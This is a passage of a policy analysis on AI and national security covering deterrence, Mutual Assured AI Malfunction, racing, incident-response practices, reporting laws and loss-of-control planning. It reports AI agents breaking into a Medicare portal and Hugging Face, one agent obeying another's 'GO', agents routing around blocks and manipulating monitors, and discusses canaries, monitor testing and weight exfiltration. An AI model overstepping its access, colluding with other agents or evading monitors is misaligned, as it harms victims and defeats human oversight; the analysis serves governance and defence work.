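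Satellites are easier to regulate than agents because launches are few and visible, and debris can often be traced to its source. Spacefaring states also accepted these rules by treaty, while *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts that rivalry over AI will make cooperation difficult. A duty to keep records and notify victims is a lighter burden on the home state than automatic liability, so governments may accept it sooner. But if a runaway agent did serious damage abroad, prompt notice would not pay for the repairs, and the victim might still have to sue a foreign company and prove negligence.

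## Deterrence between states and its limits

The victim of an AI-caused attack may never find anyone to punish or sue, so governments try to prevent attacks. One way is deterrence, which works on people who weigh the benefits of an attack against its drawbacks. AI can make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks for an attacker. An AI agent can also do damage without anyone having weighed them.

### When an attack pays

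A calculating attacker refrains when b is less than q × c, where b is its gain from attacking, c is the loss it would suffer if punished, and q is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes it. If b is 10 and c is 50, q must exceed 0.2 to deter the attack, so an attacker that expects punishment only one time in ten will attack.

AI may make it harder to identify who carried out an attack. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics leave a nuclear attacker little hope of going unidentified. The three researchers, two of whom work at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, worry that AI could lead to weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or slow-acting biological agents, and could produce disinformation that hides the culprit. They present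 these weapons as possible, not as already built.

AI may also raise b, because a lasting lead in AI could be worth far more to a government than a stolen file. If b rises from 10 to 30, q has to exceed 0.6 for deterrence to work, and once b exceeds 50, even certain punishment is not enough.

The condition assumes that the victim never punishes an innocent state. If a state faces a chance r of punishment even when it has not attacked, holding back reduces its expected loss by only (q − r) × c, where q is the chance of punishment if it attacks and c is the loss from being punished. With q at 0.5, r at 0.35 and c at 50, the reduction is 7.5, so the state still gains from an attack worth 10 even though the victim punishes half of all attacks. A government that blames its usual rival for every stray AI agent therefore weakens its own deterrent.

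### Acts that nobody decided on

Nobody at OpenAI or in the US government had weighed the benefit (b) against the expected cost (q × c) before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal that night, so a harsher threat against the United States would not have stopped it.

Threatening the AI agent itself is no more promising. Generous and his co-authors note that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They doubt that a highly capable AI outside human control would do this. If it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, then sanctions, lawsuits and perhaps even force might have no effect on it. They acknowledge that such a system may be unlikely in the near term.

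Generous and colleagues mostly recommend measures for detection and containment. They want disciplined monitoring, including a machine with no outside connections on which researchers can study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They also want more secrecy, because developers now train models on public descriptions of the methods for catching them. Generous and colleagues compare this to handing an adversary the war plans. Finally, they recommend having response teams and resources in place beforehand.

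*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes a more hopeful argument. It models an AI that compares the value of seizing control with the value of cooperating. If seizing control is worth less, the AI cooperates as long as people trust it. But an AI that expects people to strike first has more reason to fight, so the threat of a strike could either deter or provoke it.

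Today's AI agents are unlike the adversary in deterrence theory, who weighs costs and benefits consistently. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent dropped its objection when another posted "GO". Such an agent would receive a threat as one more piece of text, and nobody knows how much the threat would affect its behavior.

Developers do weigh costs, so a government can threaten them with fines. Suppose better monitoring costs a company $2 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious intrusion from 10% to 2%. If the authorities trace half of all intrusions, monitoring saves the company 4% of the fine each year on average, so the fine must exceed $50 million to make monitoring worthwhile. If they trace only one in ten, the fine must exceed $250 million.

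Such a fine could discourage companies from searching their own records for breaches, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. To prevent this, the penalty for concealing a breach or failing to search would have to be larger than the penalty for the breach itself.

A government can also announce penalties for releasing a system that has not passed an agreed check, even if the system has caused no harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this would reduce both small and ruinous accidents, since both happen when a system does not pursue what its makers intended. If the developer is abroad, the victim state can instead put pressure on the developer's government, for example by closing its market to that country's AI companies until they are regulated there, though a large bloc could do this more easily than Australia.

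### Making attacks fail

Deterrence by punishment increases the harm an attacker can expect in return, while deterrence by denial lowers the chance s that the attack succeeds. With denial included, the condition for deterrence becomes s × b < q × c. In the first example, defences that stop half of all attacks reduce the required q from 0.2 to 0.1.

Good defences work even when the attacker can't be identified, and they can also stop an AI agent that never weighed the consequences of its actions. In that case they provide protection rather than deterrence, since nobody has been dissuaded. They have to be thorough, because agents in the 2026 incidents often looked for another route when one was blocked.

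In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 AI leaders, officials and experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the top priority. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security. The ranking conflicts with the best-known proposal for AI deterrence, which requires AI projects to remain open to sabotage.

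### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and expect that a state that alone had it could dominate every other state, including nuclear-armed ones.

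Hendrycks and colleagues think states would act early to stop rival AI projects they found threatening. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would monitor one another's AI projects and declare which kinds of development they would not tolerate. They would threaten to disable any project that pursued such development, and sabotage it if the threat failed. Agreed escalating steps, from covert interference to strikes on data centres, would keep each response limited.

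Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to sabotage an AI project before it can do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike Iran, both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

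MAIM also depends on what governments believe, because a government that does not expect to be dominated has little reason to risk a war over a data centre. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US think tank IAPS, lists as its first premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The paper collects arguments for and against this premise without endorsing them all. CNAS (2026) treats it as an open question how far China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, as well as useful but less capable systems.

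### Watching a rival and drawing a line

A state can only threaten a project it knows about. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that spies who count chips and data centres will miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with a model that had cost considerably less than American ones. Research spread across many laboratories is also hard to track. A state might therefore sabotage a harmless cloud-computing project or overlook a dangerous one. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agency that can watch a rival's progress can often steal the results.

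Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot for a state to put underground easily. They also describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. Both points are fair for now, but the second will no longer hold if governments follow the advice to protect their AI assets.

Rivals may also have too little time to act. MAIM is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. The critic David Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Even with access to its own records, OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare intrusion. A huge automated research programme would be more conspicuous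 than one agent, but a rival would have to recognise it from outside.

A recursion is at least a definite red line, but a company can approach it gradually, automating a fifth of its research, then half, then nearly all. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this salami slicing and contrast it with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a US research institute that has long warned of AI takeover, states more exactly what a red line requires. There must be a level of progress that rivals can detect, and stopping a project there must actually prevent smarter-than-human AI.

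Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can also deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. That is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. Vagueness is also riskier for AI research, because a company may cross a line unintentionally during ordinary work, whereas an attack on a power grid is deliberate.

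### Whether the threat would work

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, objected that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI programme, because the state loses the programme whether it halts or its rivals sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this basic objection.

Suppose, for illustration, that dominance is worth 100 to a racing state and that it loses 5 in wasted investment if its project is sabotaged. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 95%. If further punishment by rivals raises the loss to 50, the threshold falls to 67%, which is still a high success rate for a covert operation.

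Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that MAIM must stop every programme. If rivals tie their threats to the riskiest methods, a racing state may choose safer ones. It also has to spend money on protection that would otherwise go to research. They also argue that a state confirms its belligerent intentions if it fortifies its sites and refuses to talk. This last argument is doubtful, because a state that only fears theft or sabotage would also fortify its sites.

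A target can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington expects them to, their threat to attack will not deter the United States.

Even a state willing to attempt sabotage might fail, because owners can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over several sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers undersea facilities as a hiding place, although it is unclear whether they could reach the scale that frontier training needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies a narrower problem that few engineers could solve: security has to be good enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing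 the models, yet poor enough for rival states to see the work and sabotage it.

Besides hacking and missile strikes, saboteurs can interfere with supply chains or run campaigns that feed local resentment of data centres, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026). Any of these methods may harm more than a weapons project, since a data centre that trains a new model may also run services for hospitals in a dozen countries. Under the MAIM proposal, states would distinguish the two uses and build the sensitive sites far from cities. This would protect nearby residents, but an attack could still disrupt services for hospitals and other customers elsewhere.

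### From sabotage to war

Rivals who fear a surprise may strike early. The AI Frontiers commentary describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once it seems close to superintelligence, and so wants to attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China probably would not go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But if they could see an explosive acceleration under way, it adds, they might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The rules for such a conflict are also unsettled. Generous and colleagues ask how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets.

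Unintended acts further complicate deterrence. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese AI laboratory during a crisis, Beijing could have taken the intrusion for the first step of an escalation. A developer whose training run collapses may also be unable to tell sabotage from its own mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it. But sabotage is also supposed to signal that a project has crossed a line, and a developer cannot tell from an untraced failure which state's line it crossed.

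Proponents of MAIM also reply, more generally, that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They propose talks about red lines, transparency and, eventually, verified agreements to make the danger more manageable. These measures would help whether or not anyone adopts MAIM's threats, which are harder to defend while states cannot reliably see what they are threatening.

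*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win the AGI race or slow it down. Their strategy does not require knowing how close a rival is to AGI.

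### The case for racing

Some people conclude that a state should develop advanced AI before its rivals do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) traces this reasoning through the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On this view, once AI can do AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up, and the leader could then develop weapons that overwhelm every defence. If an authoritarian government might win, a democracy that holds back risks its independence, and it cannot rely on a promise it has no way to check.

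There is also a safety argument for racing. Researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to control them. In the two-state model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a front-runner can pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners on safety to catch up. Aschenbrenner would use a decisive lead to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. On this view, the careful state has to be ahead because only the leader is able to slow down.

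*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it. The table's middle column gives the paper's payoffs to one of two states. The right-hand column subtracts an invented shared loss of 2 if one state races and 3 if both do, to represent the risk of a catastrophe for everyone.

| What happens | Payoff without shared danger | Payoff with shared danger |
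|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −2 |

Without the shared danger, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. The danger makes holding back the better choice if the rival also holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. On these figures, a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race. The decision therefore depends on how far each state trusts the other, and a state can gain or lose that trust through its own behaviour.

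Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the shared danger is large. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. These rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one still has to consider the others. But the list does not include probabilities, and the middle column still applies for a reader who puts the total near zero.

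A shared danger may not stop a race even if everyone recognises it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a state will prefer a slim chance of surviving as the winner to certain ruin as the loser. When two states compete, each also counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, which are half the total, so both deploy too early.

The benefit of winning an AI race is also uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A winner would also have to disable its rival's nuclear forces almost completely to be safe from retaliation. RAND (2026) describes competition in AI as five distinct races, including those for military power and for adoption across the economy, and argues that the value of AI depends on how much benefit remains after the losses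 from accidents and misuse. The case for racing is strongest if a short lead becomes permanent, but nobody has been able to test whether it would.

### How a leading state could reassure others

Even a lead in AI that a state seeks purely for safety can alarm its rivals, who then speed up their own work or prepare to attack. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. It can arise even when the leading state's government is not involved. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research which found that Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program of Google DeepMind, a private company, as a sign of American state power.

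Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Complete reassurance may be unnecessary, because a rival already has other reasons to doubt that an attack will come. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give decisive superiority, an 80% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50% chance that it would then attack. Suppose also that the rival counts defeat as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 15. Its expected loss from waiting is 20, so war looks better. If reassurance lowers the last probability to 30%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 12, and waiting looks better.

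A state's promise not to attack may not reassure its rivals, because a state that secretly planned to dominate them would make the same promise to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. It would also make any initial sacrifice that a peaceful state would make, since it has more to gain from the delay. A penalty for breaking the promise, such as assets that the United States would forfeit if it attacked, works better in principle. But the penalty has to outweigh the value of dominance, and a state with overwhelming power may be able to ignore it. Intentions can also change as leaders are replaced or power becomes more tempting.

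Patell and Guest therefore also consider ways to make an attack impossible, such as building AI systems that refuse to help with one. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and outsiders would find it very hard to verify them or to rule out a secret model that lacks the safeguard. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

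More modest steps are available now. The United States could keep talking to its rivals, which has little downside and may reveal whether they are considering an attack. CNAS judges that the prospects for such talks have improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough and suggest combining several.

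Foreign analysts would weigh any such clause against how the Pentagon treated Anthropic when the company insisted on limiting military use of Claude.

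## Reporting and containing AI incidents

Once an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network, somebody has to notice the agent, warn the people affected, stop it, restore the systems and find out what happened. Threats against other states no longer help the hospital at that point. The company running the agent usually has most of the information, but the government trying to protect the hospital may have no authority over that company.

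### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) because, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order made it the official term for AI of any kind.

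The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, by a lawyer who contributes to NIST's AI consortium, quotes the advice to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Companies should therefore give an agent only the access its task requires and let it reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway they monitor.

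The agencies call an AI control incident an "SI control incident". The term covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if those limits are only implicit. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in May, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and a near-miss report at that point could have helped others know what to look for.

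A control incident is defined by its source, an AI, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system. The harm in a control incident need not involve hacking, since an agent might move machinery or money without permission. The same event can be both. The Medicare breach, for example, was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Services Australia.

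An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies treat an action as instructed, and exclude it, if the agent obeyed a command that an attacker hid in a web page or if someone planted a backdoor in the model. The exclusion helps investigators because filtering out hostile commands will not stop an agent that oversteps on its own. It is less useful in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows whether there was a hostile command.

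Some of the 2026 cases are hard to classify even afterwards. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent obeyed another agent's "GO". The agent that said it was neither the operator nor an outside attacker, so the attack probably still counts as uninstructed. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's models acted uninstructed when they attacked real companies, because their operators had told them they were in a simulation.

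### From detection to investigation

The operator is best placed to detect an incident because it alone can see an agent's instructions, reasoning and commands together. A victim sees only what reaches its systems, and a government sees neither side unless it is the victim or has a legal right to the operator's records. The agencies advise operators to monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and to keep agents from accessing the logs. They also suggest canaries, such as decoy files or passwords that no legitimate task needs, so that any use of them raises an alarm. Since an agent may try to manipulate the program that monitors it, operators should test their monitors by attacking them.

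Notification depends first on the operator's decision to report an incident. The agencies ask the operator to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach others, and to give their responders timelines and transcripts. They also invite companies to send details of control incidents and near-misses to the NSA and to NIST's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the public should be told as early as feasible, where appropriate.

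A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about a week before the company sent its formal notice of the Medicare breach to a public inbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to work with the country on how developers and governments disclose such incidents.

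An AI agent's operator can contain it most easily, because the operator can stop it at once. A victim can block the agent and change its own passwords, but cannot stop the agent from moving to other targets. Disconnecting one machine is not always enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop were concerned about agents with access to several connected services. Responders have to cancel such an agent's permissions on every service.

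Participants also warned that failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds issues 720 during a two-hour managers' meeting. The October practices therefore call for automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Automatic rules can also stop more than necessary. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. It recommends judging AI systems partly by how well people can observe and contain them.

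Before restarting, the operator should rebuild the system from verified copies and replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. Incidents during training need extra care because a developer that penalises only the misconduct its monitors detect may teach the model to hide the rest. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

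The company's senior leadership decides whether to restart, whereas in aviation a regulator does. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, regulators grounded the type in March 2019, and the US regulator did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020. OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to resume its tests on 7 July 2026, even though it did not understand what the agents had been doing.

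Investigators depend on what the operator has kept. The agencies ask for the model's weights, the test environment, tamper-resistant logs and the actions that safeguards rejected. These records matter more than in an ordinary software failure because a model can respond differently under similar conditions, and investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. The agencies also recommend checking key facts with people and with models from a different family, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

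Legal advice may limit what victims learn. National Law Review recommends conducting some investigations under a lawyer's direction, which can keep the findings confidential in court. This is ordinary advice for a company that fears a lawsuit, but the agencies want that company to share its findings.

### Whether the practices neglect victims

The Mitiga co-founder who tallied the 2026 incidents for TechRadar also objects that the practices are written for developers, although none of the known victims was training or testing an agent when it was hit. He points out that the recommended monitoring leaves out identity systems, which record who or what used an account or access token. These records are especially useful to a victim because the intruding agent does not write them. Under the practices, a developer need only revoke the credentials it controls, so the victim must find and cancel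 the rest.

He is right about the intended readers but overstates his case when he says that the practices do not cover victims, since they call for developers to notify victims and share evidence. The larger weakness is that victims cannot insist on either, and the practices give them no right to a company's records if it says nothing.

Other guidance partly fills the gap. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries advised organisations that deploy agents to start with low-risk tasks and limit what the agents can access. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Workshop participants also wanted contracts to specify when a supplier must report an incident. But Services Australia was not using OpenAI's agent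 when the agent broke in, so only a law, and not better terms for customers, could have given it a right to prompt notice.

### Australia's review

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it commits officials only to consider the idea. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

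Albanese promised more than that recommendation requires. He said companies would have to report incidents and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The table separates what ministers had announced by mid-November from what they had left open.

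| Measure | Announced | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | AI companies must notify the government rapidly | The deadline and which incidents count |
| Regulator | It will be able to impose "significant penalties" | The size of the penalties |
| Independent testing | The AI Safety Institute will assess models | How much access testers will get |
| Criminal law | Officials will consider options | Whether to create any new offence |

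One of those options is a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty if its agent pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. The proposed AI version, quoted in Information Age, would apply where a model "engages in harmful conduct" and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, which is often impossible when an AI agent acts without orders.

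Much would depend on what counts as reasonable steps. According to National Law Review, the American practices, although voluntary, will probably become a benchmark for whether companies acted reasonably. If so, a developer that ran agents with its monitors switched off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, would struggle to defend itself. The quoted wording also does not specify whether the developer of an open-weight model would be responsible for copies that other people have altered.

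The government expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. There is a precedent in US aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Fines tend to discourage companies from searching their own records, and similar protection could offset that effect.

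It is uncertain whether the Medicare breach broke any existing law. HeadTopics says it did not, while *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, says this is unclear. The government has withheld the full review, which Albanese suggested was for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations match the findings.

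The announcement was still a large change of policy. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that in its national AI plan of December 2025, the government dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards and relied on existing law instead. The government now wants national AI laws by early 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet*.

### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

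The European Union, California and New York have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Main trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay", and 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
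| California | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

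None of these laws clearly covers a breach like the one in Australia, which injured nobody and disrupted no essential service. Their thresholds limit the number of trivial reports regulators receive. Without them, if one agent run in ten million went wrong, a company with two billion runs would have 200 cases to report. But the thresholds also exclude most of the minor incidents that could give early warning of serious ones. California's law is a partial exception because it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt.

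Short reporting deadlines help only once a company has noticed the problem. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened and about 30 days after learning of it. A 72-hour deadline that started with OpenAI's internal record would have cut the delay to about 57 days. A law could shorten it further only by requiring companies to monitor their agents or search their records. Even 72 hours may be slow. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability in about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years, although the HeadTopics report of his remarks gives no source for these figures.

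The reports also go to authorities in the jurisdiction that passed the law. If an AI agent entered a foreign ministry's server, a report filed with California's emergency office would not automatically reach that ministry.

US federal policy relies on voluntary reports from developers. The workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, from reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. The October practices encourage federal reports about control incidents but do not require them. A 2022 federal law directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. A power company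 would have to report an intrusion even if it did not know that an AI agent was responsible, while the agent's developer might know the cause and have no federal duty to report it.

### What government testers can examine

Government institutes could find some dangers before they cause an incident. The British and American institutes test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. For example, they can measure a model's hacking skills in simulated networks or try to get round its safeguards. They generally can't demand a model that the developer doesn't offer, inspect the training data or search the developer's records of past runs. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers on paper, since it can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

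Open-weight models present the opposite problem. Any institute can test a published one without permission, but by then nobody can recall it.

Testing before release also misses models that the developer uses only internally. An institute that tests only release candidates would not have seen the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal. The October practices are aimed especially at such non-public systems, but they rely on the company and any outside auditors it chooses.

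Australia's AI Safety Institute received A$30 million and an advisory role with no legal powers, according to IDM. *Keep Australians safe*, from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the institute's job as monitoring, testing and sharing information about AI capabilities, risks and harms. Under the November plans, the new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, welcomed the powers and the testing, but its chief executive asked where the qualified staff would come from.

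### Planning for a severe loss of control

So far, people have stopped the runaway agents that companies have disclosed. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) considers a worse case, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. It recommends preparing comprehensive emergency protocols. Nothing on this scale has happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is, so planners must draw on experience with cyberattacks and network failures.

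If the AI runs on one company's machines, that company can shut it down, but a government may not have a law written to force it to act. In June 2026, the United States used export controls against Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The EU can require a company to restrict or recall a general-purpose model. Both measures are designed to keep a model from customers, but the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions came from agents that OpenAI was running internally.

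A government may instead try to protect the systems under attack. Australian law allows the country's signals intelligence agency to intervene in a critical infrastructure operator's computers during a serious cyber incident, as a last resort. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war. No president has used it to shut down the internet, and courts might have to decide during an emergency how far it applies.

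Containment becomes much harder if a copy of the model has left the company's systems. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. Under the October practices, companies should pay particular attention to any channel through which someone could copy a model's weights.

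A copied model still needs hardware. Holding that terabyte in memory takes at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and useful large-scale work takes many more. So cloud companies could look for unexplained use of their machines and suspend any customer they find running the model. This would be less effective against a smaller model, or one running on stolen access spread across many companies.

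If a copy of the AI model is running abroad, the state that discovered it has no authority to order a shutdown there. It has to persuade the host government, which may doubt the warning or suspect that it is a rival's attempt to disable its computers. Investigators in the two countries would have to exchange technical evidence within hours, including enough detail about the model for the host to recognise the copy. The developer might regard that detail as a trade secret, and its own government might consider it militarily sensitive.

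In a 2025 paper, the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer examined more drastic options, including using specialised AI tools to fight a rogue AI, shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics over large areas. He found that existing technical options might fail against an AI that had already spread worldwide. They would also do enormous damage. Hospitals, water companies and the people trying to coordinate the response all need the same networks.

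Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet for five days in early 2011, during mass protests. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, which covered lost telecommunications and internet revenue but not the wider harm to businesses. A modern digital society would lose far more from a similar shutdown. Officials would have to restore services in the right order, since an electricity company may need a working network before it can restore power to the data centre that runs the network.

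If closing a group of data centres would cost $2 billion and the disaster it might prevent would cost $200 billion, closing them is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. But officials would have only hours to judge whether the reduction is half a point or two points, for an event that has never happened. They can settle other questions in advance, such as who may give the order, which hospitals must stay connected and whom to call at each cloud company.

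## How governments have revised their security doctrines

A government can use its security doctrine to settle in advance who may order an AI system shut down, and whether an AI agent acting without human direction counts as a threat to the nation. Most recent strategies treat AI as an asset to acquire or as a weapon in an enemy's hands. Fewer treat it as a hazard that can do harm without an enemy. National governments outside the European Union have imposed few duties on AI companies to deal with that hazard.

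### American strategy and early access to models

The Trump administration's December 2025 National Security Strategy lists American leadership in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing among its basic aims. It also relies on private companies to help the government discover, attribute and respond to attacks on American networks in real time. The strategy does not mention AI systems that act against their makers' wishes.

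The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and makes a single leader accountable for delivering each flagship project. The strategy recognizes that a model may pursue something its makers did not intend, but treats delay as the greater risk.

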